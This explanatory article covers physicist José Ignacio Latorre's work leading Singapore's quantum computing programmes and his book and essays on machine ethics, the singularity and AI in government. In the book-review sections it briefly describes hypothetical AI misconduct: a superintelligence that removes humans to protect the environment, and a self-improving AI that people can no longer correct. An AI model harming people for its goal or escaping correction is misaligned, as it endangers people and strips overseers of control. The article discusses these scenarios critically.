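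The hub aims to make quantum computers usable by people who do not build them. Latorre listed its tasks in the Centre for Quantum Technologies' *Singapore's quantum ecosystem gets a boost from three national platforms* (2022): the infrastructure for a working machine, the middleware to run it, and algorithms for practical problems. Middleware is software that translates a user's program into operations a particular machine can carry out and divides the work between quantum and conventional processors. Programs such as the data re-uploading classifier need both kinds of processor. In March 2025 the National Research Foundation set aside a further S$24.5 million for this kind of hybrid computing, according to the Centre for Quantum Technologies.

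Latorre no longer leads the hub. In 2025, Su Yi, who directs the Institute of High Performance Computing, became lead investigator for its next phase, and Latorre stayed on as a co-investigator. The Centre for Quantum Technologies reported the change in *CQT updates roles in national quantum programmes* (2025). Its biography of Latorre, which accompanies his *Letter from the Director*, still names him as lead, but that page is undated and probably out of date.

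Latorre leads the National Quantum Processor Initiative (NQPI), which the government announced with the strategy in 2024. It aims to enable Singapore to design and build its own quantum processors, which researchers will use through the hub. Three CQT investigators run its first two projects. Manas Mukherjee and Dzmitry Matsukevich are building a processor from trapped ytterbium and barium ions at NUS, while David Wilkowski is building one from neutral caesium atoms, with equipment at NUS and NTU. A third part of the programme will fund photonic components.

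Trapped-ion and neutral-atom processors both store a qubit in two energy states of a single atom. They differ in how physicists hold the atoms and make them interact. An ion carries an electric charge, so electric fields can trap it in a vacuum. Neighbouring ions repel each other and so vibrate together, and physicists can entangle two of them by using a laser to act on this shared vibration. A neutral atom has no charge, so tightly focused laser beams hold it in place. To entangle two neutral atoms, physicists briefly excite them to states in which the outer electron moves very far from the nucleus, which makes the atoms interact strongly. Trapped ions have been especially accurate, and neutral atoms are easier to assemble in large numbers.

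Neither project uses superconducting qubits, which Latorre had favoured in Abu Dhabi. CQT's strengths may explain the choice, since all three investigators had long experience with ions or atoms. The hub had already planned access to superconducting processors, and a CQT laboratory at NTU had been developing one. By December 2025 Latorre was less committed to a single technology, saying in the National University of Singapore's *Building the quantum future* (2025) that "we do not know if we have found the best way" to build quantum computers.

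### Agreements with companies

The largest agreement of this period concerns Helios, a 98-qubit trapped-ion computer made by the American company Quantinuum. In the agreement's first stage, in July 2024, Latorre represented CQT at the signing of a memorandum that gave Singapore's researchers access to Quantinuum's machines and set up joint work on computational biology, according to CQT's *Singapore to collaborate with Quantinuum in quantum computing* (2024).

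In November 2025, Quantinuum and the National Quantum Office agreed to install a Helios in Singapore. CQT takes part through the computing hub, which Su Yi was leading by then. Ling told Frontier Enterprise that the office had considered several options and picked Quantinuum for the accuracy of its qubits.

Ling also explained why simulation on ordinary computers would not be enough. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination of zeros and ones. For 25 qubits, the size of TII's largest machine, that is about 34 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop. For 50 qubits it is about 10¹⁵, which take up some 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Ling put the practical limit of simulation at around 50 error-corrected qubits. A quantum computer's accuracy matters as much as its size, because errors build up during a calculation and too many of them leave little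 more than noise.

Koh (2025) reported in *Singapore to set up first quantum computer for commercial use* that Helios will be Singapore's second quantum computer and its first for commercial use. Researchers could use a Helios machine over the internet as soon as the agreement was announced. In that announcement, Quantinuum (2025) expected to install the Singapore machine during 2026, and when it opened a research centre there in March 2026, it still said the installation would happen later that year. NSCC Singapore, which will host the computer, says on its undated page *HPC-Quantum* that it is preparing for the machine's arrival.

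CQT's agreement with Qubit Pharmaceuticals, a company with a base in Paris, is more clearly the centre's own. In April 2026 the two announced plans to develop quantum algorithms for drug discovery. Quantum computers are well suited to studying molecules because electrons obey quantum mechanics, and the computation needed for an exact result on a conventional computer grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Latorre and his CQT colleague Sergi Ramos-Calderer met the company's researchers at an industry day in Singapore a week before the announcement, according to the National University of Singapore's *Qubit Pharmaceuticals announces strategic collaboration with Singapore's Centre for Quantum Technologies* (2026). The announcement does not make his part in the research clear. In July 2026 CQT also reported work with the bank UOB on using quantum computers to value derivatives, financial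 contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

### Hype, open science and the state of quantum computing

In the 2021 interview, Latorre complained that "quantum" had become a magical word that people attach to anything, and that the media magnify laboratory results and take them out of context. He said many of his colleagues feared a "quantum winter", in which disappointment would follow the hype and funding would dry up. He was less guarded at the hub's launch in 2022, when he said that quantum computing was coming and that the question was who would be ready for it, not when.

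His second concern is that companies do a growing share of the research on quantum computers, and what they learn can become their property. Latorre argued that the public sector has a moral responsibility to ensure that this knowledge can be shared. He returned to the theme in 2025 on The Quantum Insider's *The Quantum Economy Podcast*, in an episode that also covered his views on AI. According to the podcast's summary, he proposed a "Quantum Temple", his name for a global collaboration open to regions with plenty of talent and few opportunities. NQPI fits this position well because public laboratories are building the processors. Singapore's researchers will also be able to run programs on Helios, but it fits less well because the technology remains Quantinuum's.

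On the same podcast, Latorre argued that building quantum computers at scale is still a scientific problem, not yet an engineering one. He said that superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms all face obstacles that only further fundamental research can remove. Universities and public laboratories therefore remain essential, despite the attention company announcements receive. The argument also suits Latorre's own institution, which is a public laboratory.

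Quantinuum's public position is much closer to the engineering view, although the company has not put it in those words. In October 2026 it announced an error-correction record on Helios and said the result validated its route to a fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2029 or earlier. A fault-tolerant machine corrects errors as it computes, so that they do not ruin a long calculation. It spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over several physical ones and regularly measures whether the physical qubits are still consistent with each other, without reading the information itself. A conventional program called a decoder uses these checks to work out which errors have probably occurred.

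The record came from a memory test in which Helios stored quantum information through 580,000 rounds of correction and lost it three times, or about five times per million rounds, according to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Records Three Failures in 580,000 Quantum Memory Checks* (2026). With only three failures, the data are compatible with any rate from about 1 to 15 per million. Storing information is also easier than computing with it. Within weeks, Quantinuum also reported a universal fault-tolerant computation on Helios, with graphics processors decoding the errors while the program ran, according to Ur Rehman's *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (2026). "Universal" means that the protected operations are enough, in principle, to run any quantum algorithm.

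Both results came more than a year after Latorre made his argument, and they weaken it for trapped ions because the basic method now works on a commercial machine. That machine is still too small for many of the applications companies hope for, which would need hundreds or thousands of logical qubits. Its 98 physical qubits make fewer than 98 logical ones. Quantinuum's timetable depends on reaching the necessary size by improving its existing designs, while Latorre expects at least some of the obstacles to require new physics.

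Singapore is funding work on both assumptions. In February 2026 its national quantum foundry, which makes components for research groups, agreed to develop filters with Qolab, a company co-founded by the Nobel laureate John Martinis. The filters sit beside a superconducting chip at very low temperature and block high-frequency noise that would disturb the qubits. Md Nur describes the problem as one of engineering in *Singapore researchers partner with Nobel Laureate's start-up to tackle quantum hardware bottleneck*. The foundry is a separate national programme led by A*STAR's Victor Leong, and the agreement is not Latorre's work.

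### The search for a successor

By May 2026 the National University of Singapore was looking for a new director. In *Global Search*, it invited applications and nominations worldwide for the post, which again comes with a professorship in physics. The university wants a leading researcher who also understands the quantum industry, with "a particular appreciation for industrial components, translation, and hardware aspects of quantum computation". It would prefer someone who knows Singapore's research system or is willing to become deeply involved in it. The job is broader than the one Latorre accepted in 2020, and the new director will deal with four institutions, several government agencies and five national programmes that CQT leads or co-leads.

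NUS gave no reason for the change and no date for Latorre's departure. In 2020 CQT said Ekert wished to step down, but it has published no such statement about Latorre. NUS still listed him as director in July and August 2026, and his title of Provost's Chair Professor runs until 2027. The centre had not announced a successor by the end of October.

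## How he came to write about the ethics of AI

*Ética para máquinas*, published by Planeta's imprint Ariel, went on sale on 5 February 2019, seventeen months before Latorre took over in Singapore. The sale date comes from Planeta's press sheet, *Ética para máquinas* (2019).

Three parts of Latorre's earlier work could have led him to the subject: his research with neural networks, his popular writing on quantum physics, and his interviews with Roy Glauber, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb. Latorre himself connects the bomb to AI in the first chapter. The other two links are inferences from dates and subject matter.

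He gave several interviews when the book appeared. ICCUB, his institute at the University of Barcelona, lists one in *Interview with J.I. Latorre in El Mundo*, which describes him as defending "an inevitable future" in which machines will be better than people. Aspen Institute España's *Interview to José Ignacio Latorre* (2019) announces another, which followed his lecture on the book's theme. Both notices describe his thesis but don't explain why he took up the subject.

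### Neural networks and popular science

Latorre had used neural networks on proton data since 2002, so he knew in detail how a machine learns from examples. That experience must have helped with the second part of the book, which explains artificial neurons and how programmers train them, but little suggests that it prompted him to write. The author's note on the cover lists quantum field theory, entanglement, quantum information and elementary particles, but not neural networks.

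His popular books give a better clue. CCCB lists *La Nada, o el vacío cuántico* (Nothingness, or the Quantum Vacuum, 2016) and *Cuántica, tu futuro en juego* (Quantum: Your Future at Stake, 2017). In Kapital's podcast episode *K180. José Ignacio Latorre. Mecánica cuántica*, the host quotes the opening of *Cuántica*, the first postulate of quantum mechanics, which concerns how physicists describe the information they have about a system. Gema Castellano, who interviewed Latorre about the book in 2017 for the site Informativos.Net, thought he cared more about readers accepting quantum physics as part of their lives than about their understanding it.

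In the same interview, Latorre called on governments to start legislating on AI at once, without waiting for the next generation of systems. He thought judges, governments and international institutions were already far behind. He was therefore voicing concern about AI policy more than a year before *Ética para máquinas* came out, while promoting a book on quantum physics.

A lecture he gave in Andorra that September, printed as *Futur quàntic* (2018), already contains much of his later argument, but applied to quantum computers. Latorre told his audience that these machines would break the codes that protect bank transfers and email. He compared the ignorance of politicians and business people with that of most people at the end of the Second World War, who did not realise that physicists were learning to control the nucleus. Audiences always asked him when this would happen, but he thought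 it was more important to ask whether it would be controlled by a nation, which is subject to international law, or by a corporation such as Google. He mentioned AI only in passing, as something that quantum computers would help to train. A year and a half later he had moved the comparison with the atomic bomb from quantum computing to AI.

### The Glauber interviews

Glauber shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of optical coherence, which describes the quantum properties of light. In 1943, aged 18, he was taking both undergraduate and doctoral courses at Harvard when a government emissary asked to see him. He then sent his belongings to an unexplained postal address and boarded a train without knowing where he was going, according to Planeta's synopsis of *La última voz*. The train took him to Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed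 the atomic bomb.

Latorre produced *That's the story*, a documentary in which Glauber tells this story. María Teresa Soto-Sanfiel, a communication researcher at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, directed it with Òscar Cusó, and the Benasque science centre took part, as the University of Barcelona's *The UB hosts the presentation of ʻThatʼs the storyʼ* (2015) reports. Screenings had begun by late 2014. More than 30 institutions and broadcasters, including CERN, MIT and Spanish public television, have shown the film, according to the Centro de Ciencias de Benasque Pedro Pascual's page *That's the story*.

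Latorre did not present the film as a work about ethics. In his synopsis for a Copenhagen screening, which the Niels Bohr Archive reproduces, he promised first-hand information on life at Los Alamos, the scientists, the first nuclear test, the bombing of Japan and the political aftermath. In February 2015, *La Vanguardia* and two other Spanish papers ran a headline saying that the survivor of the group "avoids ethical reflection", and the science agency Sinc reported that Glauber "taught us not to judge".

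Glauber also recalled that he was not allowed near the first test because he was only a theorist, so he and a few others watched for it from Sandia Peak, near Albuquerque. The others gave up, but Glauber stayed awake until 5.30 a.m., when it was "as if the sun rose in the south". Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Roy Glauber and His Time in Los Alamos*, which retells the episode, adds that for most of the scientists and their families the bombing of Japan simply meant an end to years of secrecy.

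Latorre and Soto-Sanfiel later turned the film into a book, *The Last Voice*. Their author biographies, reproduced by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, call the documentary "the seed of this book". The biographies also list Latorre's Singapore title, so the book appeared after July 2020. That was too late to influence *Ética para máquinas*, though the interviews and the film could have done so.

### The lesson of Los Alamos

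In a section of *Ética para máquinas* called "Killer machines", Latorre (2019) tells the story of the atomic bomb. Glauber told him that many scientists at Los Alamos wanted to demonstrate the weapon in Japan without causing casualties, but they had no say in the final decision. They had begun the work because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, but they continued just as hard after Hitler's death. Latorre thinks they were driven by the need to show the world what they could do. Most did not think about the harm, or realise that they would lose control of the bomb once it was finished. Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf later put as much effort into preventing its use as they had into building it.

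Latorre concludes that people create instruments that outgrow their original purpose, and that reason and ethics then lose control of how they are used. He explains that he gave the bomb this much space because he does not believe humanity has learned the lesson, and because he thinks current advances in AI will probably take some terrible turns. This is his clearest statement of how he got from Glauber to AI. It also goes further than the film did. The newspapers of 2015 saw Glauber avoiding the ethical question, but Latorre writes in 2019 that the interview shows the question in all its force.

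Latorre counts Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, among the scientists without a voice, but Oppenheimer sat on a panel of four physicists who advised the government in June 1945 that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. This error affects the lesson Latorre draws, because some of the bomb's makers did have influence over its use, and they used that influence to support dropping it on a target. Latorre also reports a consensus among historians that the United States dropped the bomb to impress the Soviet Union and not to defeat Japan, but historians still argue about this.

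The comparison with AI holds best for the makers' motives. AI companies also justify their speed by pointing to rivals, and such a justification can persist after the situation that produced it has ended, as it did in 1945. The comparison is weaker on control. The army took the bomb away from the people who had built it, and a few politicians and officers decided when to use it. An AI company usually runs its models on computers it controls and can change or withdraw them after release, unless it publishes their weights, which anyone can then copy. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard far more easily than software.

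Another difference, which matters more for the rest of the book, is that a bomb does not decide anything. Latorre says so at the end of the chapter, where he holds the scientists, the people who gave the order and the pilot responsible for Hiroshima, since responsibility "is not transferred to inanimate objects". Los Alamos therefore illustrates how makers can lose control of a machine to other people. Latorre turns next to a danger it cannot illustrate, that people might lose control to the machine itself.

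### The argument of the book

Latorre's central argument in the book is that people have handed one task after another to machines. They first gave up physical work, and their bodies weakened. Then they gave up calculation, and now they use a phone even to divide a restaurant bill by two. Machines that learn are starting to make decisions as well. Latorre expects them to run whole fleets of cars, assist or replace judges and doctors, and eventually govern, with the advantage that nobody can bribe them. He thinks an AI will at some point be able to improve itself and that people will then no longer be able to change its ethics, so they must give it good ethics beforehand. The cover describes this as leaving the machines "a good legacy: the human".

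This summary of the later parts relies largely on a review by Estebaranz Escribano (2021), in *Etica para máquinas*, which also retells the book's main moral example. An agitated man with a gun tries to rob a bank and shoots dead one of the police officers who confront him. A security robot has its rifle trained on the robber, and the question is what it should do.

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is an unconditional command to act only on a rule that you could want everyone to follow, whatever the result in a particular case. Latorre takes "do not kill" as such a rule and finds it irrefutable. A robot that obeyed it would not shoot the robber, even if he went on to kill more people. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone affected, so a robot that followed it would shoot the robber because several people might die otherwise.

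The utilitarian answer, however, depends as much on the robot's forecast as on its ethics. Suppose the robot expects two more victims if the man keeps shooting and puts the chance of that at 90 per cent. An average of 1.8 people will then die if it holds fire, and one will die if it shoots. If the man is lowering his gun and the chance is only 20 per cent, the average number of deaths from holding fire falls to 0.4, and under the same rule the robot should not shoot. The Kantian answer is also open to question, since Kant himself defended the death penalty for murderers and would not have accepted an absolute ban on killing.

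According to the review, Latorre thinks programmers should consider the categorical imperative, but he admits that a robot cannot resolve a dilemma that people have not resolved. This is a serious difficulty for his programme, because if humans have to give machines an ethics before it is too late, someone must choose which one, and in the example two respectable ethical theories require opposite actions.

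The book also discusses whether the car, the driver or the maker of the AI should pay when a self-driving car hits a parked one. Estebaranz Escribano notes that many people object to holding the machine liable because the company would then escape any penalty and have less reason to prevent fatal errors. This objection fits the view in the first chapter that responsibility stays with people.

In the last part, humans load the first ethics, but the AI then adjusts it to suit its goals. Latorre hopes that the AI will become more peaceful as it does so, as humans have, and the book draws on the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined over history. But Pinker's evidence is about people, who depend on each other and can be punished, and neither would be true of an AI far stronger than everyone else.

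### The singularity

CCCB Lab, the online magazine of the Barcelona cultural centre, published an advance excerpt from the book. In it, Latorre discusses the singularity, the supposed point at which an AI able to improve itself passes human intelligence. He traces the idea from a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, through a 1993 article by Vernor Vinge, to Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

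He argues that once an algorithm can improve itself, each improved version is better at making improvements and so produces a still better one. He compares the algorithm to a brilliant pupil who overtakes the schoolteachers, then the professors, and finally has to learn alone. A machine would go further than the pupil because its capacity is not limited by the size of a skull and it does not die.

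Latorre calls this logic overwhelming, but it assumes that the machine gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they get harder to find. He does not discuss this assumption in the excerpt. If every version is 50 per cent better than the last, ten steps multiply the starting ability by about 58. If instead the gains halve each time, from 50 per cent to 25 to 12.5 and so on, the machine keeps improving but never reaches 2.4 times its starting ability.

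He then asks whether there would be one superintelligence or several, and argues both sides. In favour of one, he suggests that two such minds might merge, as scientists join forces on problems too hard for one person. He adds a computer model in which virtual traders stake equal sums and draw lots for the pot, and bad luck eventually ruins all but one, who owns everything. In favour of several, he argues that a field advances faster when people approach it differently, and that a species with little genetic variety copes badly with sudden change. Latorre suspects that a solitary superintelligence would be "supremely bored", but he does not choose between the two possibilities.

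The case for a single mind assumes that it would be peaceful, because it could get everything it needed without violence. Estebaranz Escribano's account of the same part of the book includes a counterexample, in which an AI assigned to protect the environment might redesign the economy or remove humans as the most destructive species. The assumption fails in the second case because people are an obstacle to the AI's goal.

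### Two reviews

Both academic reviews are favourable and mostly descriptive. In *Ética para máquinas*, written for a journal on technology in education, Rexachs del Rosario (2020) finds the book broad and "not catastrophist", and highlights its questions about which decisions people should delegate and who is responsible for a badly programmed algorithm. Estebaranz Escribano recommends it to all readers and praises Latorre for taking up a subject that people seldom discuss. Philosophers and computer scientists had been publishing on machine ethics for well over a decade by 2019, though the claim may be true of the general public.

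Neither reviewer tests the arguments or the facts, some of which are wrong. For example, Latorre writes that the Soviet Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded, released a hundred million times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but the real figure is about three thousand times.

### Handing government to machines

Latorre set out his political case most fully in *¿Ética para máquinas?*, an article for the May 2026 issue of the magazine *Telos* (Latorre, 2026). Asked whether machines should have ethics, he answers with "an emphatic yes". He extends the book's sequence of handovers, arguing that if strong machines weakened our bodies and calculating machines weakened our arithmetic, machines that decide will weaken our moral judgement. This assumes that judgement is a skill that fades without use, which is plausible for an official who approves a computer's recommendations all day, but less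 so for the many choices that nobody delegates.

His remedy is a new social contract. Philosophers such as Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau asked which freedoms people give up in return for the protection of a group. Latorre wants the new contract to be between nature, humans and AI. The AI would have rights and duties and would help to draft it. Machines would pay taxes, and he sees no alternative to a universal basic income once paid work becomes a privilege.

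He gives one worked example, the award of a public building contract. An AI trained under strict supervision evaluates the bids and records a reasoned verdict, which stays secret. The human committee then discusses the bids and decides. If its decision matches the AI's verdict, the contract goes ahead. If not, the committee has to explain why it disagrees, and a higher body settles the dispute. If that body finds that the AI was wrong, the AI's training is revised. Otherwise, the AI's choice stands. Latorre expects corruption to disappear gradually under this system.

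The order of the steps is sensible, because the committee cannot copy an answer it has not seen. But disagreeing with the AI brings extra work and an inquiry, so officials would learn to guess its answer. A company that could predict the AI's choices would write its bids to suit them, and one flawed model could distort every tender in the country.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz has raised the underlying objection, though she was speaking at an event with Spain's digital minister, not replying to Latorre. She argued that democracy is a conversation, and that people who delegate it to machines leave it to technology executives, who want to accumulate power (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). Applied to the building contract, her argument means that whoever trains and supervises the AI gains a share in every decision it helps to make.

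Latorre shares much of this worry. He names corporations allied with authoritarian governments as the great danger, and hopes instead for open science, with every university able to build advanced models. If that happened, it would answer Véliz's complaint about executives, but citizens would still be handing over part of the discussion, which she regards as a loss in itself. Latorre considers AI's place in government unavoidable and wants to settle the terms.

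### Human agency and regulation

On the 2025 podcast where he proposed his "Quantum Temple", Latorre argued that people who build AI, including any superintelligence, should centre their designs on human agency, trust and intent. This is a change of emphasis from a book whose cover carries the claim that machines will govern us. The two positions are compatible if people can overrule the machine, as the higher body can in his building example. But he expects AI to be beyond correction after the singularity, and the positions would then conflict.

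The Quantum Insider, which publishes the podcast, credits him with "decades of work in machine ethics", but his publications do not support that. Before *Cuántica* and *La Nada*, his books were a physics textbook and notes on special relativity, and he called for legislation in 2017, only eight years before the podcast. By then he had worked with neural networks for more than two decades, and the publisher may have combined that work with his writing on ethics.

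Latorre returned to regulation in a recent talk for Aprendemos Juntos, a video series by the bank BBVA. According to Video Highlight's *Inteligencia artificial*, an automatic summary of the recording, he argued that the law must protect children from misleading education and old people from malicious attacks. He also said that without regulation a few would get rich and everyone else would live worse. The summary is a weaker source than his own texts.

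In the talk, Latorre also describes how a postdoctoral researcher at his centre gave a research problem to an AI, which solved it and wrote a complete scientific paper. The researcher wondered whether to publish it under a human name. Latorre took the question to the centre's 25 principal investigators, who agreed to hold a retreat on it. Having written in general terms about machines taking decisions away from people, he now had to decide what his own institution would accept as a scientist's work.

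### The forecasts in late 2026

Latorre predicted in 2019 that algorithms would become the most faithful companions of lonely and elderly people, who would confide in them, insult them and "divorce" them. The first part of his prediction came true quickly. Companion chatbots are now ordinary consumer products, and Latorre has a personal AI called Constanza.

Latorre described an early stage of self-improvement, in which people use programs to search for better neural networks, and a later stage, in which AI would direct the search itself. NNPDF already selects its settings in the first way. The complete paper that an AI produced for the postdoctoral researcher suggests that machines can now do a good deal of research on their own, but it is not evidence that an AI can improve its own design, which Latorre's chain also requires.

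In Andorra, Latorre expected quantum computers to train the next layer of AI. So far he has been wrong, because developers still train their models on conventional chips. He gave no date for his prediction that technology would solve the problem of energy supply, so it cannot yet be proved wrong.
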